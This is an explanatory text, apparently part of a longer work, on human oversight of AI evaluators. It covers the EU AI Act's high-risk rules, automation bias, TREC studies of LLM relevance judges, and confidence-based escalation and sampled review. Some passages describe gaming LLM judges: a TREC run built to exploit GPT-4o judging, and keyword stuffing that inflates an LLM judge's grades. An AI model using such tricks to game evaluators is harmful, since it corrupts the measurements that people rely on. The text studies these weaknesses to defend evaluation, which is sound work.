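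Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a deployer can meet all these requirements and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. Since SCHUFA, the test is whether the outcome depends decisively on the machine's output. An official may be trained, warned about automation bias and free to override every score, but if she hardly ever does so because she relies on the scores, the machine may still be making the decisions.

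### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act has two routes to high-risk status. The first, through product law, covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment. Much medical software takes this route because of Rule 11. The second is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. A use that is not on the list is not high-risk by this route, even if it falls within one of these areas. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

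On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its reading of these rules for comment in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. This resembles the medical categories, but the Commission wants to make the stated purpose harder to manipulate. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them if the sales material promotes them.

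This matters for AI evaluators because many are general tools. A vendor might sell a program that scores any text against any rubric and prohibit exam marking in its contract, but show a graded school essay on its home page. Under the draft, the program would probably be high-risk. If the vendor really does exclude such uses but a university sets the program up to mark exams, the university has changed the intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties.

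Providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts either. If one model picks out the arguments in an essay, another scores them and a third converts the scores into a grade, the European Commission would classify the three as one system, because together they influence the decision about the student.

### Four exemptions, and who works first

A use on the Annex III list is not high-risk if the provider can show that one of four exemptions in Article 6(3) applies. For most of them, it matters whether the person or the machine works first. The essay examples below are again invented, but the limits come from the Commission's draft.

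| Exemption | Order of work | Essay marking that might qualify | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Any | Sorting essays by the question the student chose | Scoring or ranking the essays |
| Improving a completed human activity | Person, then machine | Flagging an examiner's comment that contradicts her mark | Producing a materially different mark |
| Detecting patterns in decisions, or departures from them | Person, then machine, then a person again before anything changes | Showing that marks for one question were far below those of earlier years | Changing marks without proper human review |
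| Preparatory task | Machine, then person | Finding the relevant part of the marking scheme | Recommending a mark for the essay |

The European Commission says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system whose purpose is on the high-risk list, so a provider cannot turn a high-risk evaluator into a low-risk one by adding an examiner who must approve its marks. The IMDRF similarly advises assigning a category before adding safeguards. However, the Commission accepts that the type and degree of human involvement can help to show that an exemption applies.

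These positions are compatible because the machine's task is what matters, and that task depends partly on what a person has already done. With one examiner and one machine, the machine has a smaller task if it checks a finished mark for contradictions than if it proposes a mark before the examiner has read the essay.

The draft requires that all necessary steps of the human assessment be complete before a machine looks for patterns, and that any later human review be meaningful. These requirements are hard to check. Examiners might learn to enter a quick provisional mark, wait for the software to flag it, and correct it until the flag disappears. They would appear to have marked the work first, although the software had in effect set the mark. A regulator would have to watch examiners at work to know whether they had met the requirements.

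Few AI evaluators used for a purpose on the list will be exempt. The European Commission states that scoring or ranking material relevant to a decision, or sorting it into "useful" and "less useful", is more than a narrow procedural task. A specific evaluation of the case is more than preparation. These activities make up most of an AI evaluator's work. This reading is consistent with the SCHUFA judgment, in which the CJEU refused to treat a credit score as a mere preparatory act. An independent second examiner is also unlikely to qualify as an improvement, because it is meant to produce a mark that may differ from the first.

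A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list, however small its task. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as her reliability or her performance at work. A mark for an essay arguably evaluates the student's ability, so this rule alone would make most marking software high-risk.

The profiling condition is also hard to reconcile with one of the Act's own examples. A recital lists software that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading as something that could be exempt, but the Commission's draft denies the exemption to software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. A finding that Ms Keller marked unusually harshly in June describes her performance at work as well as the marks. The draft suggests that quality-assurance software can qualify if it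 doesn't evaluate individual staff, so the provider may have to report on questions or groups of examiners and leave out names.

Providers decide for themselves whether they are exempt. They must document their reasons and register the system in a public EU database, and the authorities can later reclassify it and fine a provider that circumvented the rules. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority checks the claim before the system goes on sale. They also point out that the exemption for detecting patterns relies on a human to review the machine's findings, and that the reviewer may simply accept them. The Act's clause on automation bias is meant for this danger, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover a system whose provider has claimed the exemption.

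The guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm Arendt. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. These dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

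These duties apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling an essay evaluator to private colleges in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years. But many evaluators run on a language model that its developer replaces every few months, and a regulator could reasonably consider a new model a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Until these dates, Article 22 of the GDPR is the more important rule for a student who objects to a machine's mark.

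### Judgments that a machine may not make alone

A few provisions go beyond requiring oversight. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity.

Adding a police officer who approves each prediction would not make a banned system legal, because the problem is the evidence behind the judgment. A person's age, neighbourhood and temperament are not evidence of a crime, even if an officer reviews them too. Most human-in-the-loop rules, by contrast, allow almost any machine judgment as long as somebody checks it.

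Recital 61 of the Act states that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that a human must make the final decision. The binding part of the Act is weaker. It classifies AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier give one argument for reserving the verdict to a judge, which is that nobody has an independent answer key for a legal dispute. Only another legal procedure, such as an appeal, can establish whether a judgment was correct. A developer who claims that an AI judge is 95% accurate can therefore only mean that it agrees with human judges in 95% of cases.

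The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows a platform to remove a post by purely automated means, but the user can complain. Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Machines can thus settle the millions of easy cases, and people become involved when somebody objects. This arrangement depends on users noticing that a decision has affected them. The author of a deleted post receives a notice, but the arrangement doesn't help someone harmed by a dangerous post that an evaluator wrongly left online, unless she reports the post herself. "Supervision" is also vague, and a platform could claim that one employee supervises the automated handling of a thousand complaints.

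### Which AI evaluators fall under the Act

An LLM judge easily meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes software that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. Whether the strict duties apply depends on what it judges. Evaluating learning outcomes is on the Annex III list, so an evaluator that marks exams is high-risk. Testing AI models and ranking chatbots for the public are not on the list.

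The Act's strict rules can apply to one use of a program and not to another, even if its prompt and error rate are the same in both. For example, a company might use an evaluator to flag rule violations in transcripts of customer service chats. The evaluator is probably not high-risk if a software agent wrote the company's side of each chat. But it falls under the employment heading of Annex III if an employee wrote that side and the company uses the flags to assess her performance.

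An evaluator that checks a high-risk system is harder to classify, and its status depends on whether its verdicts affect individual cases or only measure quality. Suppose software ranks job applicants and an LLM judge reviews each ranking and can send it back. The judge's output helps determine who gets an interview, so the European Commission would treat the judge and the software as a single high-risk system. If the judge only tests the software once a month on invented applicants, it is separate and does not influence any individual decision, so it should fall outside the high-risk category.

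A separate chapter covers the largest general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The evaluation must follow standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article does not require people to judge the results, so a developer could have one model attack another, a third judge the results, and a manager read the summary.

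The difference from exam marking is striking, since a wrong verdict on a widely used model could affect far more people than a wrong mark. But a student has a right at stake in the judgment of their own exam, whereas no single transcript in a safety test decides anybody's future. A developer that tests a model on 200,000 conversations could not have people read them all, and requiring this would probably lead to fewer tests. This is an argument for letting machines deliver the individual verdicts, but it doesn't justify leaving open who must examine the evidence before a release.

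### Do overseers catch the errors?

Article 14 protects people only if overseers notice when a system goes wrong. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether overseers do this with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or had been programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow the advice in both cases, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

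The experiment was large and tested professionals, which makes it more persuasive than many laboratory studies of automation, most of which tested a few dozen students. Its result is a problem for a law that relies on overseers to protect fundamental rights, among other things. However, discrimination is especially hard to catch one case at a time. A recommendation to hire Marco instead of Anna may look reasonable, and the bias appears only when somebody counts a few hundred such recommendations. By contrast, an examiner who reads an ironic essay that the evaluator took literally has all the evidence she needs in that one essay. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on individual overseers to detect discrimination, but weaker evidence about mistakes that are visible in a single case.

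Counting outcomes is also an imperfect test of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target. Selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, which suggests that such small numbers are weak evidence. The overseer also has to apply European discrimination law, which relies more on context than on a fixed ratio, and she might reasonably conclude that the selection was fair.

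Their main criticism concerns the clause on automation bias, which they believe is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names no other, although people are also prone to the opposite error of dismissing good advice from a machine. The clause requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider could easily treat this as a duty to print a warning, but people who know about a bias may still fail to resist it.

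The duty also falls only on the provider. Research links automation bias to the design of the screen, which the provider controls, but also to tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for the outcome, most of which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier think that Article 26(2) can plausibly be read to extend the duty to deployers, since an overseer who doesn't know about the bias lacks part of the "necessary competence". A court might not agree, because the article does not mention automation bias.

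Enforcement would be hard in either case. When an examiner approves a wrong mark, she may have relied too much on the evaluator, or she may have read the essay and made the same mistake independently. A regulator couldn't tell which from one decision, and would need many decisions or an expert to examine the working conditions. Time stamps could help, for instance by showing that she approved 60 essays in ten minutes. A deployer could also collect better evidence in advance by adding essays with deliberately wrong marks to the queue and recording how many she catches, though this would take up some of the examiners' time.

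If the law penalises only excessive trust, it creates another risk, because providers then have a reason to design systems that encourage people to reject good advice. The extra mistakes harm both the deployer and the people affected. A student gains nothing from human oversight if an examiner lowers a correct mark, for example. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk, preferring occasional human error to a shift of power to machines.

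They propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that the requirements can change as the evidence does. Testing each oversight arrangement with real people would be the most thorough approach, but they doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. They have so far published one harmonised standard for the Act, which covers how providers manage quality, and are still developing the rest.

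## 2023–2025: levels of automation for relevance judgments

In 2023, search researchers drew up a scale of automation levels for relevance judgments. In 2024, some of their colleagues tested human oversight with real people, despite the expense, by comparing paid assessors with an AI evaluator and with two combinations of both.

Relevance judgments are verdicts on whether a document or answer meets a searcher's need. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1991, uses these judgments to compare search systems. Teams run their systems on the same set of questions, called topics. Nobody could read millions of documents for each topic, so the organisers pool the top results from all the systems and an assessor reads only the pool. The assessor's grades become the answer key for scoring every system, and any document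 outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, give the example of a contest with 50 topics and 129 systems, which produced a pool of more than 86,000 documents. Judging them took over 700 hours, or about half a minute per document, and cost about $15,000. In February 2023 they had GPT-3.5 grade the 10,828 passages from a later contest for $111.90, or about one cent each. A human judgment in a similar task had cost 25 cents.

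Since the 1990s, search researchers had also been checking whether a different assessor would change the ranking of the systems, and they could run the same check with a machine as the assessor.

### The four levels

Faggioli and colleagues arranged the options on a spectrum with four levels. The same group renamed the two middle levels in a 2024 Communications of the ACM column, changing "AI assistance" to "model in the loop" and "human verification" to "human in the loop". The table uses the newer names and lists the nearest of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for each.

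| Level | Who decides | Example | Open question | Nearest level from 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The assessor | She reads the document, with keywords highlighted | None, since this was the usual practice | 1 |
| Model in the loop | The assessor, using material that an LLM has prepared | She judges an LLM's summary of the document | How can LLMs help her judge faster and more reliably? | 1 for the verdict, though the analysis is partly automatic |
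| Human in the loop | The LLM proposes, and the assessor has the last word where she steps in | She accepts or rejects the LLM's verdict after reading its reasons | Which parts of the job need a person, and where should LLMs not replace people? | 5 if she checks every verdict, 7 or higher for verdicts she never sees |
| Fully automated | The LLM | It grades the whole pool | In which cases can LLMs replace human judgments entirely? | 7 to 10, depending on what it reports |

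*Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) included another version of the spectrum, which assigned each arrangement a percentage of human and machine work, such as 80% human and 20% machine for judging from summaries. The percentages for one arrangement added up to only 90%. More seriously, a split of the work doesn't show whether the human or the machine makes the final decision.

The second level has the same weakness as the air traffic warning tool. The assessor has full authority over the relevance judgment, but if the summary omits the one paragraph that answers the question, she will reject the document without knowing the paragraph was there.

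"Human in the loop" covers two arrangements that the 2012 weapons definitions would separate. The assessor may check every verdict, or she may step in only when two or more LLMs disagree about a passage. If two LLMs agree on 900 of 1,000 passages, she settles the other 100 and is out of the loop for the 900, whose verdicts take effect without her. The IMDRF would call the whole second arrangement conditionally autonomous. Agreement between LLMs is also a weaker sign of accuracy than it seems. Faggioli and colleagues warn that models trained on similar web text may make highly correlated judgments, so two of them can easily be wrong about the same passage.

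The group hoped to find the level of automation at which people and machines each do what they are good at. Crootof, Kaminski and Price call a similar hope a trap when lawmakers rely on it, but search researchers were able to test theirs.

### The comparison at TREC 2024

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared four ways of judging relevance in the TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages and then writes an answer from them. The comparison covered only the retrieval step. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, each containing one system's results for all 301 topics, which came from recent Bing searches.

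The AI evaluator was UMBRELA, an open-source copy of a method from Microsoft's Bing, which had used LLMs alongside expert labellers since late 2022. UMBRELA prompts GPT-4o to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage fits and how trustworthy it is, then grade the passage from 0 to 3. *UMBRELA* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, had reported significant correlations with human judgments on five earlier contests.

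| Method | Topics | What the assessor did |
|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 27 | Graded the whole pool |
| Filtering | 29 | Graded the passages that UMBRELA had not discarded as irrelevant, without seeing its grades |
| Post-editing | 30 | Saw UMBRELA's grades for the passages it had not discarded, and could change them |
| Fully automatic | 301 | Nothing |

UMBRELA's filter reduced the assessors' reading by about 40%. The main question was whether the methods would put the 77 runs in the same order, which the researchers measured with Kendall's tau, the same rank correlation as in the 2014 meta-analysis of automation experiments. For example, human grades might rank four systems A, B, C, D, while machine grades rank them B, A, C, D. Of the six pairs, five are in the same order and one is reversed, so

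$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

If there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is $(1 - \tau)/2$.

On the 27 topics that both UMBRELA and the fully manual assessors graded, their rankings of runs by nDCG@20 had a tau of 0.89, so the two rankings ordered about one pair of runs in 18 differently. nDCG@20 covers the first 20 results and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. For two scores that covered the first 100 results, tau was 0.94 and 0.93.

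Upadhyay and colleagues then compared the two mixed methods with fully manual judging. The mixed methods came no closer to the manual ranking than UMBRELA did alone, and the researchers concluded that adding people raised costs without any obvious tangible benefit.

This is weaker evidence against human review than it sounds. UMBRELA and the fully manual assessors had graded the same topics, but the mixed methods covered different ones. That put the mixed methods at a disadvantage, because a system that does well on one set of topics may do worse on another. The mixed methods also let UMBRELA discard passages before anyone saw them, so the assessors could correct a grade that was too generous but could not restore a relevant passage that UMBRELA had discarded. Nobody tested having a person check every verdict.

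UMBRELA was generally more lenient than the assessors. In the fully manual comparison, UMBRELA and the assessors both gave 263 passages the top grade, but the assessors graded another 384 of UMBRELA's top passages one level lower. For a question about what Marius changed in the Roman empire, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a page of clues that described him without naming him, but the assessor rejected it. The assessors also made mistakes. For a question about cancer rates on the east coast, one gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA had graded the passage irrelevant, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed.

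Seeing the machine's grades may also have influenced the assessors. On single topics, the average tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the assessors' was 0.62 with filtering, where the assessors did not see UMBRELA's grades, and 0.72 with post-editing, where they did. The two conditions used different topics, which could explain some of the gap, but automation bias would also raise agreement when assessors see the grades.

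### Soboroff's ceiling

Ian Soboroff of NIST, who co-wrote the comparison, opposes fully automatic judging. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) argues that the answer key limits what a test can measure, because a system that is better than the key will look worse than it is. A system gets a perfect score by ranking every document that the key marks as relevant above all the others. If a new system finds a relevant document that the judge wrongly rejected and ranks it first, its score falls, because the key marks that document as irrelevant.

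Soboroff admits that human keys also impose a ceiling on measured performance. He accepts that ceiling because search systems are supposed to extend what people can do, so human performance is the ideal. He objects to an LLM's ceiling because the systems being tested probably use the same LLM or a newer one. A system built on a better model would lose points wherever it corrected a mistake in the older model's key.

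He had seen something similar in 2001, when he and two colleagues marked randomly chosen documents from a pool as relevant and the best systems came out looking like the worst. Many systems tend to find the same relevant documents, so the random marks in effect favored systems that returned what most others did, and the best systems got no credit for finding what the others had missed.

One reply is that the judge can have information that the systems it scores lack. Soboroff accepts this for an LLM that has learned from human judgments on the test topics, provided that the systems have not. Faggioli and colleagues had already seen that this is hard to extend further. If people have to supply the extra information, the judging still depends on them, and if a program can collect it, a search system probably could too.

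Cheap judging removes part of the ceiling on a new system's score. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026), an LLM judges every document that any of the systems retrieves. A new system then doesn't lose points for retrieving documents that nobody has judged, as it would with an older set of human judgments, but it still loses points wherever the LLM misjudges a document.

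### How a ranking can survive wrong verdicts

The main defence of UMBRELA is that a ranking of systems can be right even if many of the individual relevance judgments behind it are wrong. In 1998 Ellen Voorhees showed that people often disagree about relevance, but that replacing one assessor's judgments with another's hardly changes the order of the systems. The GPT-3.5 experiment of 2023 gave a similar result. GPT-3.5's chance-corrected agreement with the official assessors on individual passages was only 0.26, while a similar comparison between two sets of human judgments had reached 0.52. But the run that scored best with the human grades also scored best with GPT-3.5's.

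Averaging over topics explains much of this. UMBRELA's ranking of the runs matched the human ranking only moderately on single topics (average tau 0.55), but tau rose to 0.89 over all 27 topics. If a judge wrongly accepts one irrelevant passage in five, whichever system found it, all the systems score too high, but the better ones usually stay ahead.

Even then, a less accurate judge makes systems harder to tell apart. In the 2023 experiment, 72% of the pairs of runs differed significantly on one common measure using human grades, compared with 65% using GPT-3.5's.

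The defence also requires that the judge's mistakes do not favour particular systems. If they do, each additional topic adds to the unfair lead and makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Averaging also does not help when someone acts on a single verdict, such as the mark for a student's essay.

### Circularity

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, argue that an LLM judge's mistakes will favour systems built with the same LLM, a problem called circularity. Both co-wrote the 2023 paper on the spectrum, which had already warned of this problem.

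A Waterloo team designed a run to exploit automatic judging at TREC 2024. The team collected passages from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o judge them, and ranked them by those judgments. The run ranked 5th under UMBRELA, which also uses GPT-4o, but 28th under the human assessors' grades.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They reordered the results in each run by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new lists twice, once with the same grades and once with human ones. Among the top 60 runs, tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means the two rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. Twelve runs scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades.

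The simulation is close to a worst case, because each run used the same grades later used to score it, whereas a real team would have to imitate them. But the reordering also improved the runs by human standards. A developer therefore has a good reason to build an LLM judge into a search system, and may cause the problem without trying to cheat.

Clarke and Dietz also questioned the tau of 0.89 in the original comparison. It was raised by including runs so weak that any judge could tell them from the rest. Among the top 20 runs, which a new system has to beat, tau was only 0.51, so about one pair in four changed places. Their objection is reasonable, but runs of similar quality would probably also change places if a second group of people judged them. Upadhyay and colleagues had no budget for a second group, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement is due to UMBRELA.

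### The dispute since 2025

The two sides have since come to agree on some points. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) present *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* as a middle position. Their co-authors include Clarke as well as Nick Craswell of Microsoft, who had worked on the TREC comparison. They accept UMBRELA as a valid judge of systems that don't use LLM evaluators, but not of systems that use UMBRELA itself. They suggest reserving one family of LLMs for judging, or taking a vote among several and excluding any related to the system being judged.

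They also describe how the design company Canva tests its search function without human relevance judgments. An LLM invents a document, some similar and dissimilar ones, and a query from a user who wants to find the first document again, so the developers know the right answer from the start. Canva's search system contained no LLM, which reduced the risk of circularity. The company later tested changes on real users, so people still influenced the final choice.

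TREC kept its human assessors. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that people graded 22 topics in 2025, and that an ensemble of LLMs from several developers ranked the runs very similarly, with more disagreement on single topics. In the published nDCG@30 scores, the same ten runs lead under both methods, but 11 of the 45 pairs among them are reversed, which again gives a tau of 0.51. These reversals may mean little because many of the runs were almost tied, with only 0.013 between the fourth and the ninth under human grades.

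The assessors no longer worked entirely without machines. GPT-4.1 helped break each long question into smaller parts, which people reviewed and edited. A passage's grade depended on how many parts it covered. This is closer to "model in the loop" than to the first level of the spectrum.

*NormasTCU* (2026) tested an LLM judge on a specialised collection in Brazilian Portuguese and found its grades too generous. The judge was good enough to compare systems by scores that depend on how high the relevant documents rank, but not by scores that only count how many are in the first ten results. LLM judges can also be open to manipulation. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which adding query words to an irrelevant document raised its grade.

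Developers of new evaluators have begun to respond to Clarke and Dietz. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) presents an automatic method for evaluating written reports. It calculates rank correlations separately for a set of high-priority systems and uses different families of LLMs to guard against circularity. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a longer-term aim of letting an LLM decide the cases where it is confident and leaving the rest to people. This would protect the answer key only if the LLM's confidence is usually low when its verdict is wrong.

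## 2024–2026: machine judges with sampled or triggered human review

A team with some human verdicts for comparison can test whether an LLM is less confident when its verdict is wrong. Since 2024, researchers have developed two designs that use a limited number of human verdicts. In *escalation*, the machine decides the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to people. In *sampled review*, the machine judges every case and people judge a random sample of the same cases, which shows how far off the machine is on average.

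### Escalation, step by step

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had LLM judges choose the better of two texts, such as two chatbot replies. The first step is to measure the judge's confidence. A program can read the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, or ask the model how sure it is. Both methods produced figures far too high. On one set of chatbot replies, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72% of the pairs, and its confidence differed from the actual rate of agreement by an average of about 22 percentage points.

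A method called simulated annotators did better. The prompt shows the model a few choices that one person made earlier, and the model then judges the new pair. The program repeats this with examples from other people, usually five people in all, and averages the results. Confidence is low when the simulated people disagree. This method cut the average miss to 9.5 points, but a control with random labels on the examples cut it to about 11, so most of the gain on this dataset did not depend on imitating real people's preferences.

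In the second step, the team sets the threshold using a few hundred pairs that people have already judged. It chooses how much disagreement it will tolerate and starts with a very strict threshold. It then counts how often the machine disagrees with people on the pairs above the threshold, and calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. If that upper bound is within the tolerance, the team lowers the threshold and tries again. Here is an invented example with a tolerance of 10% and a bound that holds with 90% confidence.

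| Threshold | Pairs at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% | Continue |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% | Continue |
| 0.85 | 300 | 26 | 8.7% | 11.1% | Stop |

The threshold stays at 0.90 because a judge with a true rate of 11% could easily produce the observed rate in the last row, even though that rate is below 10%. When Jung and colleagues used the observed rate alone to set the threshold for GPT-4-turbo judging summaries, the judge met its target in fewer than half of 1,000 runs.

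The procedure comes with a guarantee:

$$P(\text{machine agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Here $\lambda$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the calibration pairs were misleading. In these experiments $\delta$ is 10%.

In the third step, the program sends each pair to a small, cheap model first. If that model's confidence is below its threshold, the program sends the pair to a stronger model, which has its own threshold. The main experiments used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. All three are long out of date, but the method works with any model.

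| Test | Target agreement | Pairs the models settled | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena replies | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4-turbo never met either target when it judged every pair alone. Whether the method saves money depends on its settings. With five simulated annotators, the Chatbot Arena test cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about each pair. With one, it cost about a third less than that baseline and still settled 61% of the pairs.

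"Escalate" in the paper's title means passing a case to a stronger model. If the last model is also unsure, the comparison stays unsettled, which would happen in about 3,700 of every 10,000 comparisons at the 85% target. If a company handed these to people, the IMDRF would call the arrangement conditionally autonomous. The reviewers would get difficult cases. When several people judged the same Chatbot Arena replies, an average of 90% agreed with the majority on pairs that the models had settled, but only 82% on the unsettled pairs. One reviewer's opinion is therefore less reliable on the cases sent for human review.

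### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee applies to the average over the settled cases, so an 85% target allows up to 1,500 wrong verdicts in every 10,000, and they may all concern the same kind of question. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested this assumption by calibrating on replies from some chatbots and judging replies from others, and the method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs.

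Screening agents' transcripts for violations is harder, because violations are rare. Suppose one transcript in 100 breaks a rule and an evaluator confidently clears them all. It agrees with people 99% of the time and passes a 90% test, but misses every violation. The method's original tests used paired choices, where neither answer is rare. A company using it for screening would have to calibrate the miss rate separately, on transcripts that people had already identified as violations, and it may have few of those.

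Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) also point out, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, that dropping the cases an evaluator leaves unsettled can bias the comparison between models. If the evaluator tends to abstain on hard questions, a model that is especially good at them loses its advantage in the final score. Having people settle those cases removes the bias but reduces the amount of human work saved.

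### Sampled review and its arithmetic

Sampled review is for questions about a whole collection, such as how many of a chatbot's replies are acceptable. The machine scores all $N$ replies. People score $n$ of them, drawn at random, and the team adds the average gap between human and machine scores to the machine's overall average:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S}(h_j - m_j)$$

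Here $m_i$ is the machine's score for reply $i$, $h_j$ is the human score for reply $j$, and $S$ is the random sample. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The approximate variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\sigma_m^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{h-m}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the machine's scores and $\sigma_{h-m}$ that of the gap. More machine scores shrink only the first term.

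Suppose an evaluator passes 74% of 10,000 replies. People then judge 400 of them without seeing its verdicts and disagree with it on 50. It passed 33 that they fail, and it failed 17 that they pass. The average gap is $(17 - 33)/400 = -0.04$, so the corrected pass rate is 70%. The standard deviation is about 0.45 for both the human and the machine scores and about 0.35 for the gap, which gives a standard error of

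$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45^2}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.35^2}{400}} \approx 0.018$$

The 400 human scores alone would have given a standard error of $0.45/\sqrt{400} = 0.0225$. To reach 0.018 without the machine, people would have had to judge about 620 replies, so the 10,000 machine verdicts replaced about 220 human ones. If the team reduces the weight of the machine's scores to the best value, about two thirds, the standard error falls to 0.0164, equivalent to 750 human scores.

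The machine's uncorrected average has a standard error of 0.0045. A chart showing 74% with such a narrow margin would look much more trustworthy than the corrected figure, although the 74% is probably four points too high. Many teams publish uncorrected averages. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes such as combining several prompts. The paper proposes a different correction, which builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate.

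### How many human ratings

Kim starts from the other end and asks how many human ratings a study needs. Suppose that it would need $n^*$ ratings if people did all the work. With machine ratings of $N$ items, Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number that people still have to rate:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^* - 1}{1 - \rho^2}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the human ratings and the values predicted from the machine's ratings. In Kim's example, $n^*$ is 200 and $\rho^2$ is 0.7. With 2,000 machine ratings, people have to rate only 65 items. However many items the machine rates, people must still rate at least $n^*(1 - \rho^2)$, which is 60 here.

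A $\rho^2$ of 0.7 means a correlation of 0.84, which is high. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. If an evaluator's correlation with human ratings were no higher, people would still have to provide at least 156 of the 200 ratings.

The calculation also requires an estimate of $\rho^2$ from a pilot study, and an overestimate leads to too few human reviews. If the true value in Kim's example were 0.5, the 65 human ratings would be worth about 126 instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The method also assumes that the human ratings are the right standard, which Kim calls a pragmatic choice in many clinical settings, where experts' ratings may be unreliable.

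If the evaluator is good at some kinds of cases and poor at others, reviewers should spend more of their time on the kinds it judges poorly. Kim gives an example of 1,000 items in two equal groups, with $\rho^2$ of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The plan that needs the fewest ratings has people rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the gain is small. In Kim's comparisons the gain was at most 12.9%, and that required a large gap between the groups.

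### The limit of two

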